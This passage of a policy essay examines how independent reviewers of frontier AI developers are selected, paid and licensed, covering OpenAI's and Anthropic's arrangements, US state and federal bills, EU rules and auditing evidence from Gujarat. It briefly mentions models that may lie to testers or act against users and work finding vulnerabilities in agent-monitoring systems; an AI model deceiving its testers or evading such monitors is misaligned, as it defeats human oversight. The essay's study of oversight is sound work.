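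Transluce has accepted a tighter restriction. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only about released models. If the internal model turned out to be much more deceptive than the public ones, Transluce could not publish that result, but it could report it to the Safety and Security Committee. This independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has authority over OpenAI and will receive the full, unredacted findings. Still, a company's strongest models are often the ones it hasn't released, and the restriction in effect gives OpenAI a veto over publishing findings about them.

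Delaying publication can be reasonable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when OpenAI set out principles for outside assessors in September, it asked for time to fix problems before assessors published them. If a reviewer discovers a way to break into a company's servers, it should let the company repair them first. The argument for delay is weaker if a reviewer finds that a model lies to its testers, because publishing that would give attackers little help, and the company might release the model before anyone heard about the finding.

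Reviewers have pushed hardest for the right to explain these conditions. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency". Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. Apollo has already made its concerns public. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Apollo might be unable to tell whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Such a warning keeps readers from taking an inconclusive report as reassurance, but it doesn't give Apollo the missing access.

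### Auditors under the White House Accord

The US government has asked companies to bring in outside auditors but lets the companies choose them. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Anthropic says the accord includes a pledge to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators".

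The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed a timetable with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company now has to do:

- By 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

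These published commitments do not define independence or competence for the auditor. The list describes the board committee as independent but requires only that the auditor be external. A company could meet the auditor commitment by signing a contract with any outside firm on the last day of the year. The commitments also set no date by which the auditor has to finish.

The order of the deadlines is also odd. An auditor needs a standard to check against, but the companies have to hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due. The standards are also internal, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had met them without saying whether they were any good.

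OpenAI presents its four embedded assessments as part of how it is meeting the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If they count, companies can satisfy the accord with work of quite different depth, from METR's search through a training run to a brief inspection by a firm that has never tested an AI model. The December deadline may encourage companies to pick reviewers they can sign quickly. For Anthropic and OpenAI, those are probably groups they already work with, some of which are very capable. The other four companies may have a harder choice to make in four weeks.

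### The case for letting companies choose

Companies that choose their own reviewers can start quickly because they don't need a law, a licensing system or an agreed exam. OpenAI signed its four agreements about nine weeks after Altman's pledge. Whatever their faults, the agreements will give outsiders access to internal models and training records that no US law currently requires OpenAI to show them.

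A company may also show more to people it trusts. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR and Redwood Research published similar work on OpenAI's monitoring, with similar results. Letting a stranger look for vulnerabilities in these systems would be a serious risk, so it is understandable for a company to prefer someone whose discretion it has tested on smaller projects.

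Reviewers chosen by the company do not always write flattering reviews. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's February risk report on 8 May. Five months later, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR staff employee-like access, which it could easily have withheld if it had wanted to punish the criticism. This is decent evidence that a company can tolerate a fairly critical reviewer that it chose itself.

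METR's reviews of the February and August reports are less useful as evidence of how Anthropic would act in a real crisis. METR accepted both times that the catastrophic risk was low, which gave Anthropic no reason to stop developing or selling a model. A company might react very differently to a reviewer who said it should stop, especially with billions of dollars at stake.

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. He thinks it has too few staff and that its social ties to AI company employees leave it with too little independence. His most general objection is that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Amodei's comparison with banks fails on this point, because a bank can't replace a government supervisor it dislikes. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced that METR could publish without a veto. That change answers part of his complaint,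 since METR can now publish conclusions Anthropic dislikes, but METR still needs Anthropic's permission to review it again.

Even an unspoken threat can have an effect, because anyone running a reviewing organisation knows that a company may not invite it back and that other companies will notice how it treated the last one. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the four companies covered had shaped the exercise. The terms included a "silent exit option", which would let a company pull out without the public finding out. METR may have needed to offer this to get four competitors to take part, but it also lets a company leave just when the findings become uncomfortable.

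Choosing by invitation also tends to favour groups that were chosen before. METR lists five reviews of all or part of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and it is now also one of OpenAI's four embedded reviewers. It has become very good at this work partly through practice. New groups can't gain the same experience without access, so companies can honestly say that few others are qualified.

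### Whether the trust's approval is enough

Anthropic's trust partly addresses the objection that the company chooses its own reviewers. The trustees can reject a reviewer Anthropic proposes for a risk report, and they can request a review that the policy wouldn't otherwise require. Together, these powers would let them refuse a lenient reviewer for an alarming report, then request a review if Anthropic tried to go without one. OpenAI's board committee seems to have less say at this stage. It hears disputes and reads the unredacted findings, but Transluce describes no role for it in choosing the reviewers.

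But the trustees can only approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic proposes, so they can't bring in a critic it leaves out. Their approval also doesn't determine how many questions a reviewer can ask or whether Anthropic will invite the same reviewer again. And the policy doesn't mention embedded reviewers, so it doesn't clearly give the trust a say over the METR team that has the deepest access.

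Anthropic could also take the power away, because its board can change the Responsible Scaling Policy without the trust's consent after consulting it. The trustees elect some of the directors, so they would have some influence over the board's decision. Anthropic would also have to publish the change, so outsiders would notice. But a company under severe commercial pressure might accept some bad publicity to avoid a review that would be much more damaging.

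Outsiders also have little way of telling whether the trustees examine each reviewer closely or approve every name quickly, because the policy doesn't require Anthropic or the trustees to publish the candidates they considered or their reasons for approving one. Anthropic plans to commission a third-party check, about once a year, of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. That check could confirm that the trustees gave their approval, but not that they chose well, and Anthropic would choose that reviewer too.

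A fixed appointment would deal with dismissal more directly. If a reviewer were appointed for three years and only the trust could end the term early, Anthropic would still choose the reviewer but could no longer quietly drop it after a harsh report. The reviewer would have less reason to soften its findings in the first year, though it might become more cautious about criticizing Anthropic as the third year ended. Anthropic would lose some flexibility, including the freedom to replace a reviewer that turned out to be slow or careless.

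Anthropic's own policy says that the best long-term approach is probably for third parties, rather than the companies themselves, to govern all frontier developers. These third parties would decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is good enough. In the meantime, the policy suggests, independent bodies might review these arguments voluntarily.

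## Reviewers licensed or assigned by an overseer or government

Several proposals would take at least part of the choice away from companies now. In the milder version, an overseer keeps a list of approved reviewers and the company hires one from it. Stronger proposals have a public body assign the reviewer or do the review with its own staff. The White House Accord allows a company to hire a firm that has never tested an AI model, and either approach would prevent that. But a company hiring from a list could still look for the most agreeable reviewer on it.

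### An overseer for auditors

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a new profession of private auditors with deep access to AI companies' confidential information. The auditors would verify companies' safety and security claims and compare their practices with their own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions and how it uses unreleased models, because a model can do harm before release.

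AI evaluation groups would set up an accreditation programme for auditors, with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialities. A group might then qualify to judge claims about biological weapons but not a company's computer security. Policymakers would also create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets. The nonprofit could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over the nonprofit's standards.

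The paper also defines four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how much they can establish. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly vouch only for a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole company. Auditors at the upper levels take still less for granted, and at level 4 they could rule out any material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They think levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

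Readers can tell from a licence that the auditor is competent, and from the audit's level how thoroughly it checked. Greenblatt's outside reviewers would assume that the company had told them the truth, so even the most competent could miss a deliberate lie.

The paper proposes requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships and imposing waiting periods on people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. It also proposes standard contract terms to make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor, and calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

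Some of the paper's contributors have a stake in the subject. They include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which now work inside AI companies, and of the AI Underwriting Company, which insures against AI risks. The paper notes that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. Miles Brundage, the lead author, founded AVERI, a nonprofit institute that promotes such audits. Its funders include the AI Underwriting Company and current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Their involvement is unsurprising, since the people who do this work know most about it. But if existing evaluators run the accreditation programme, they could write entry tests that suit their own organisations. The government's final say over the separate overseer's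 standards is a partial safeguard.

### Independent verification organisations

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, developed a more market-based version called "regulatory markets". Under it, AI developers would have to buy oversight from private regulators, which the government would license and hold to account. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed a voluntary version that he likens to bank supervision. Developers that opted in would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Fathom, a nonprofit, turned Ball's version into model legislation, according to the AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The licensed bodies are now usually called independent verification organisations, or IVOs.

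Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets safety outcomes, licensed organisations compete to check whether AI systems meet them, and companies opt in to earn trust and legal clarity. Fathom's opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, compares this kind of verification to a crash test and contrasts it with an audit of whether a company kept its word. The contrast is useful because a company could pass such an audit by perfectly following a weak safety policy.

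Supporters also hope IVOs will keep up with the technology. Daniel King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praises the approach for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute. Legislators don't have to decide in 2026 how to test a model for deception in 2029. But the government still has to judge whether an applicant's testing plan is good, which is easier than writing the plan but requires people who understand the tests.

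### What Illinois requires of an auditor

California, New York and Illinois all have frontier AI safety laws, but only Illinois requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026 (JURIST, *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026). From 1 January 2028, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor every year.

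The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result.

An accounting firm that had once hired two AI safety specialists could argue that it met the competence test, and the act doesn't require an official to approve auditors in advance. The act bars financial ties between the developer and the auditing organisation, but it only requires the report to list any conflicts of the individuals who do the audit. Anthropic's policy is stricter because its ban on conflicts also covers individual reviewers.

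Auditors can see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. To protect its secrets, the company may require them to read on its premises, limit their notes and bar them from taking copies. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted version. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version, so the auditor may be the only outsider who has seen the redacted material.

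The auditor checks whether the company has met the act's requirements, which include writing and following a safety framework. The company writes that framework itself, so this is the kind of audit that Fathom considers insufficient.

### The FRONTIER Act's auditors and verifiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill introduced in July by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require both kinds of check. Developers that have more than $50 million in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would need a yearly compliance audit. The bill's tests for these auditors match those in Illinois almost word for word. One difference is that developers would have to send the federal government an unredacted copy of anything they redacted for publication.

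Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending would also have to hire a licensed IVO. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences. An earlier draft had given that job to the director of the government's existing AI standards centre, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

To get a licence, an applicant would submit a plan that covered:

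- the benchmarks and methods it would use to judge a developer, and how it would keep them up to date;
- how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer made them;
- its subcontractors, and the technical qualifications of everyone doing the work.

The Under Secretary would have to find that the plan was adequate and that the applicant had shown its independence from the AI industry. The bill leaves the details of independence to later regulations, which must require IVOs to report their funding sources and check their staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. Someone would still have to decide whether a group that takes donations from AI company employees counts as independent.

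A licensed IVO would have stronger rights than the reviewers that companies have invited so far. It could demand unredacted records and access to staff. The company could impose only security rules narrowly tailored to protecting its secrets. The IVO would report any material limit on its access. At least every six months, it would send its assessment to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't soften the text before officials saw it.

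An IVO that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only after a new finding. METR can tell the public that a company should stop, but it has no comparable way to seek an order.

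The bill was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. It would prevent states from imposing their own auditing duties on frontier developers. The sponsors' summary names the Illinois law as a target.

### Connecticut's pilot and California's failed bill

Connecticut has gone further than any other state with IVOs. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the Department of Consumer Protection will approve up to five of them for a pilot that starts in October 2027 and ends in March 2031. Verification will be voluntary for developers.

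Each applicant must name the harms it wants to prevent and propose a definition of acceptable risk, along with measurements and targets. It also submits its conflict-of-interest policies, its governance structure and its staff's qualifications. Hadfield, whom Fathom quotes welcoming the law, describes a system in which the government sets the safety outcomes, but in Connecticut the applicants draft them and the department approves or rejects them. A small state department may have little choice but to rely on applicants' drafts, but an applicant could propose a standard that its likely customers already meet.

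The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) describes an earlier version of the pilot, in which verifiers would have checked compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. Under the final act, they check AI models against standards that reflect "best practices", which leaves much more to the verifier's judgment.

If someone sues a verified developer for injury or property damage that its certificate was meant to cover, the developer can use the certificate as evidence unless it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a required correction. The certificate doesn't protect it from enforcement by the state. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have gone further. According to AI Frontiers, it would have shielded developers from tort liability, meaning lawsuits over harm, if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited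 by the attorney general. The bill failed this session. A full shield would attract more developers than Connecticut's modest benefit, but it would also give them a stronger reason to seek a lenient verifier.

### Whether licensed firms would compete on leniency

AI Frontiers argues that these schemes share a design flaw, because developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. Suppose two licensed IVOs examine similar models. One wants a three-month delay so that the developer can build better safeguards, and the other accepts a promise to improve monitoring. Most developers would rather hire the second, which gives the first a reason to demand less. Both could keep their licences, because a licence only guarantees that an IVO meets a minimum standard.

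Having so few customers would add to the pressure on an IVO. Only a handful of companies would be large enough to need one under the FRONTIER Act, so an IVO that lost one customer might lose much of its income.

Fathom replies that the bill holds developers and verifiers to a single public standard, and that the government can revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proves inadequate. But the standard is very loose, requiring only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. An IVO that put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent would calculate an expected loss of $50 billion and approve the model, while one that put it at 15 percent would calculate a loss of $150 billion and reject it. No current test could settle which estimate is right, so it would be hard to tell whether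 an IVO that approved the model was being lenient or was honestly optimistic.

The threat of losing a licence helps more. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. An IVO would therefore have a good reason to report problems in writing. But it might also list dozens of minor deficiencies to protect itself, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

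But the threat is weak if failures rarely come to light. If lax safeguards had a 1 percent chance each year of causing a visible disaster, a lenient IVO would have about a 95 percent chance of going five years without one. The Under Secretary could revoke a licence before a disaster, but would need staff who could find flaws in an IVO's work. The bill also requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on whether IVOs are independent of the industry. Those reports would help show whether IVOs in general were becoming more lenient, though probably too late for any particular model.

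### Making insurers carry the risk

AI Frontiers would replace this arrangement with mandatory liability insurance. A developer would have to buy cover for the harm its models might do, and the insurer would assess that risk to set the price. The developer would still choose and pay the insurer, but a lenient insurer would lose its own money when claims came in, whereas a lenient IVO mostly risks its licence.

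An essay by the Institute for Law and AI gives a further reason to expect insurers to reduce risk. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but gets no reward for that and so spends too little on fire protection. An insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood gains from every fire that doesn't spread. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI companies would gain if a safety method developed at one prevented accidents at the others.

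Insurers don't seem eager for the job. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Another insurer, Mosaic, considers the technology too much of a "black box". CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes the reluctance to insurers being unable to see which models their customers run or whether the safeguards those customers describe exist. It also notes that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, and that insurers learned to price the risk but not to verify security. Those problems mainly concern businesses that use AI, not developers. A law that required developers to buy insurance could also require them to open their records to the insurer.

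Very large disasters are a harder problem for the proposal. If an insurer covered up to $5 billion and a model did $100 billion of damage, the insurer would bear only a twentieth of the loss. Its incentive to investigate would be weakest for the catastrophes these laws are meant to prevent. An insurer also has no obvious reason to publish what it learns. The public might see that one company's premium was twice another's, but not whether the company had hidden a worrying test result. Mandatory insurance could supplement public reviews but would be a poor substitute for them.

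### When a public body should do the work

A government could avoid competition for the company's favour by assigning reviewers or doing the reviews itself. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked at how nine existing systems divide the work between public and private auditors. They mostly chose US industries that count as critical infrastructure and innovate quickly. The nine systems cover:

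- the airworthiness of civil aircraft;
- radio-frequency devices;
- cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, at government contractors and in the power grid;
- large online platforms, under EU rules;
- listed companies' annual reports;
- the risks of financial securities;
- medical software.

For each system, the researchers asked who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. They then scored the industry on the severity and uncertainty of its risks, the sensitivity of the information and the cost of checking companies' claims. Some measures were rough. They gauged uncertainty, for example, by the length of international technical standards and the share still under development. They also measured how much a few firms dominated each market.

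Public bodies did more of the auditing where these scores were high and a few firms dominated the industry. In aviation, they are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only check the auditors. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially tests that need access to a model's inner workings. They think private firms under public oversight may be more efficient at auditing a company's governance and security, and at tests that need only the model's answers.

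An unredacted risk report doesn't fit neatly into either group. It includes governance questions that a private firm could handle, but its conclusions often rest on sensitive details about models and training. A government could have its own staff judge the most sensitive sections and a licensed auditor check whether the company kept its commitments.

The study gives only modest support for public auditing. It didn't measure whether any of the nine systems worked well. It assumed that a system is effective when its auditors suit the conditions of the industry, and then described which kinds of auditors go with which conditions. Governments may have taken over aviation safety because it works better that way, or because crashes made the public demand it. Nine cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

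Stein and colleagues also suggest a middle course in which a public body keeps a pool of private auditors and appoints one to each audit based on expertise. Public money and industry fees would fund the system. The company couldn't reward a lenient auditor with another contract. In a field experiment in India, a package of reforms that included assigning auditors to factories led to more truthful reports. The pool of AI auditors might be very small, though, and an agency that excluded everyone with ties like METR's could be left with groups that had never read an unredacted risk report.

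### Skill and political pressure inside government

Stein and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI. They recommend that government institutes build expertise by carrying out audits themselves, as the UK AI Security Institute has begun to do. Connecticut's pilot looks poorly resourced by comparison. The act requires the consumer protection department to run the pilot "within available appropriations", so the department may have to judge plans for testing frontier AI without new money.

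Politicians could also steer the choice of reviewers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official who licenses IVOs. An administration that wanted faster AI development could license undemanding verifiers, and one that disliked a particular company could favour that company's harshest critics. The bill limits this by listing the findings the official must make before granting or revoking a licence, and by allowing expert panels to advise. These safeguards wouldn't stop a determined administration, but they would make its interference easier to see.

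Governments are also not neutral about AI companies, because they buy AI systems and want their own countries' developers to stay ahead. An assigned reviewer no longer has to please the company, but it may have to please the agency that assigns it work. The nonprofit overseer that Brundage and colleagues propose would give auditors some independence from politicians, though the government would still approve the overseer's standards.

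### The EU's experts and evaluators

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission chooses a scientific panel of independent experts to advise on general-purpose AI models. Members must have expertise in AI, be independent of every provider of AI systems or models, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. They must also maintain confidentiality and publicly declare their interests. The panel can alert the EU's AI Office to a possible systemic risk. The Commission can appoint panel members, or other independent experts who meet the same criteria, to evaluate a model, and the developer has no say in the choice.

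The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, gives companies more discretion. Signatories normally hire independent external evaluators for the most capable models. Evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing, experience of testing models, suitable information security and an agreement to protect commercial secrets. These requirements resemble Greenblatt's security test and add the competence test that he left out, but they don't include a deposit or other sign of commitment.

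A signatory can do without external evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searches early and can't find anyone qualified. The second exception is understandable in a field with so few evaluators, but it means a company with very demanding standards for evaluators could end up with none. This makes the Commission's power to appoint its own experts an important safeguard.

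| Scheme | Who selects | Who pays | Conflict rules | Confidentiality rules | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Developer | Developer | No financial interest between the two organisations; pay can't depend on the result; auditor lists staff conflicts | Developer may require on-site reading and restrict notes and copies | Law; audits start in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act compliance audit | Developer | Developer | Same as Illinois | Same as Illinois | Bill; pending in September 2026 |
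| FRONTIER Act IVO | Developer, from a federal list | Typically the developer | Independence from the AI industry; IVO reports its funding and checks its staff | Narrowly tailored security rules; IVO reports material limits on access | Bill; pending in September 2026 |
| Connecticut pilot | Developer, from up to five approved IVOs | Typically the developer | Applicant submits its own policies; state can remove an IVO that isn't independent | None specific to IVOs | Law; pilot runs from October 2027 to March 2031 |
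| EU scientific panel | European Commission | European Commission | Independence from all AI providers; public declaration of interests | Duty of confidentiality | In force |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer | Usually the developer | Evaluator must be independent | Information security and an agreement to protect secrets | Voluntary |

### The time it takes to license anyone

Licensing is slow compared with the technology. If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 January 2027, the Under Secretary would have until the end of June to write the licensing rules. The largest developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the first licence for one able to do the work. Even if that licence came out on the same day as the rules, a developer could wait until mid-2028 to hire an IVO, and the first assessment might not arrive until the end of that year. By comparison, OpenAI signed agreements with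 four reviewers in about nine weeks.

Approved methods could also go out of date. The bill would require applicants to explain how they will update their tests, and would revoke the licence of an IVO whose methods become obsolete. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's findings lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Illinois requires only one audit a year, and a company may replace every model the auditor examined before the next audit.

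An overseer could shorten the wait by giving provisional licences to groups that have already reviewed AI companies. METR and Apollo Research could probably start within weeks. But the companies chose those groups, so the first official list would look much like the one the companies already use. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that philanthropists, investors and insurers could pay for independent assessments of existing audits and publish the results, which would not require a new law. An overseer that later drew up a list would have some evidence of which reviewers did careful work.

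## Whether payment by the reviewed company biases the review

Under the Illinois law and most of the licensing proposals, a developer pays the reviewer it hires. Suppose a reviewer with a $2 million annual contract finds a serious problem. It would have a 90 percent chance of keeping the contract if it wrote a gentle report, but a 50 percent chance if it wrote a critical one. Writing the honest, critical report would therefore cost the reviewer 40 percent of $2 million, or $800,000, on average.

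A lenient reviewer can also lose money if someone discovers the leniency. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, honesty is more profitable only if exposure would cost the reviewer more than $8 million, which is four years' income from the contract. If the chance is one in a hundred, exposure would have to cost more than $80 million, which is more than a small organisation has to lose.

These figures depend heavily on what the reviewer counts as a loss. If the company normally renews nine years out of ten, a reviewer that gets through the next renewal can expect about $20 million before the contract ends. A critical report then costs it $8 million on average, and exposure has to cost $80 million to offset that, even if it happens one time in ten. But a reviewer that spends $1.8 million a year on the work makes only $200,000 in profit, so losing the contract would hurt its finances much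 less. Staff who might lose their jobs would probably still consider the whole $2 million.

Suppose an overseer assigns the reviewer and rehires it 90 percent of the time, whatever it concludes. A critical report then costs the reviewer nothing, so even a small chance of exposure makes honesty more profitable. This only works if the overseer doesn't mind criticism. If it dislikes the trouble and rehires only 80 percent of critical reviewers, a critical report costs the reviewer an expected $200,000, and exposure has to cost it more than $2 million to make honesty more profitable.

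The calculation leaves out professional pride, and many people would write the honest report anyway. The best experiment on how many would do so took place among factories in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays a private firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement.

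The existing system had several safeguards. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certificates every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for filing false reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Some said a factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200 at the time. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors presumably skipped some measurements.

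The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places.
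- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors that they might. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59 percent exceeded it. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough for a factory to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious.

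| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm reported higher pollution at plants that hadn't hired it. The difference therefore didn't come from better firms joining the scheme. This matters for choosing AI reviewers, because a firm would have got the same result on an initial test of competence or character whichever rules it then worked under.

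A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution at plants under the new rules had also fallen, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants had cleaned up. Factories had good reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit and had cut off utilities at about one plant in ten in the year before the study.

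The researchers introduced the rules together, so the experiment doesn't show what independent payment achieved by itself. Duflo and colleagues think each part needed the others. If nobody rechecks the readings, a factory can bribe even a well-paid auditor. If factories still choose their auditors, an auditor gains from a reputation for leniency even when someone rechecks its work. And if the fee doesn't cover the measurements, even a randomly assigned auditor may skip them. The researchers have some evidence that the accuracy bonuses helped in the second year, but it doesn't come from the random assignment.

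### What the experiment means for AI reviews

The most useful part of the package, repeat measurement, may be the hardest to copy. An engineering college can return to the same chimney ten days later and take another reading, but nobody can measure in the same way whether Anthropic's catastrophic risk was "low" in July 2026. The closest equivalent would be a second reviewer who reads the same unredacted evidence without knowing the first reviewer's conclusion. If the two disagreed, one might have been lenient, but honest experts can also interpret this evidence differently. For example, METR got very different results when it analysed Anthropic's benchmark scores in different ways.

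Checks would work better on the facts in a review. A second team could rerun a test for dangerous abilities, or confirm that the first team had read the incident records it cited. In the opening example, if an overseer rechecked one review in five and always caught leniency, being caught would have to cost the reviewer $4 million to deter leniency, down from $8 million. An overseer could plausibly impose a loss of that size if it also withheld future assignments from lenient reviewers.

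Random assignment also needs enough reviewers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, and they offered to do more audits than the scheme needed. By contrast, Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations that specialise in testing the safety of frontier AI have only a few hundred full-time employees in total. If only four groups could do a review, each would expect to review the same company again fairly soon. Although the company couldn't choose among them, it could still make the next visit pleasant or difficult.

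The fee is easier to copy, because an overseer could work out what a proper review costs and bar anyone from charging less. A firm that offered to repeat the Hugging Face investigation for $50,000, about an eighth of what the model use alone was worth, would probably skip most of the reading.

We should not expect an 80 percent improvement in AI reviews. Everyone involved in Gujarat thought the old system was broken, whereas METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reports. Duflo and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to other industries. But the experiment makes it hard to argue that certificates, rotation and the threat of losing a licence are enough when the company still hires and pays the reviewer.

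### Evidence from auditors and credit-rating agencies

Credit ratings are closer to a risk review than pollution readings are, because a rating is a judgment about whether a borrower will repay. The borrower usually pays for it. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers plausibly had more business at stake. This fits the renewal calculation, in which the temptation grows with the value of the contract.

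In a 2011 study, Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside a single rating agency. One team, which was closer to the business side, rated complex bundles of debt, and the other monitored the ratings afterwards. The monitoring team's judgments were more accurate, and the size of the gap between the two teams' judgments helped predict later downgrades. An outside reviewer with a consulting arm could similarly separate the people who judge the evidence from the people who look after the client.

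Some evidence suggests that payment doesn't bias reviewers. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied US companies in financial distress, whose auditors had to decide whether to warn that the company might not survive. Auditors who earned more from a client were no less likely to give the warning. The researchers thought that the fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the fees. Their data can't rule out bias, because a company in deeper trouble may both pay more for its audit and deserve a warning more. But the study is a good reason not to assume that every paid reviewer is lenient.

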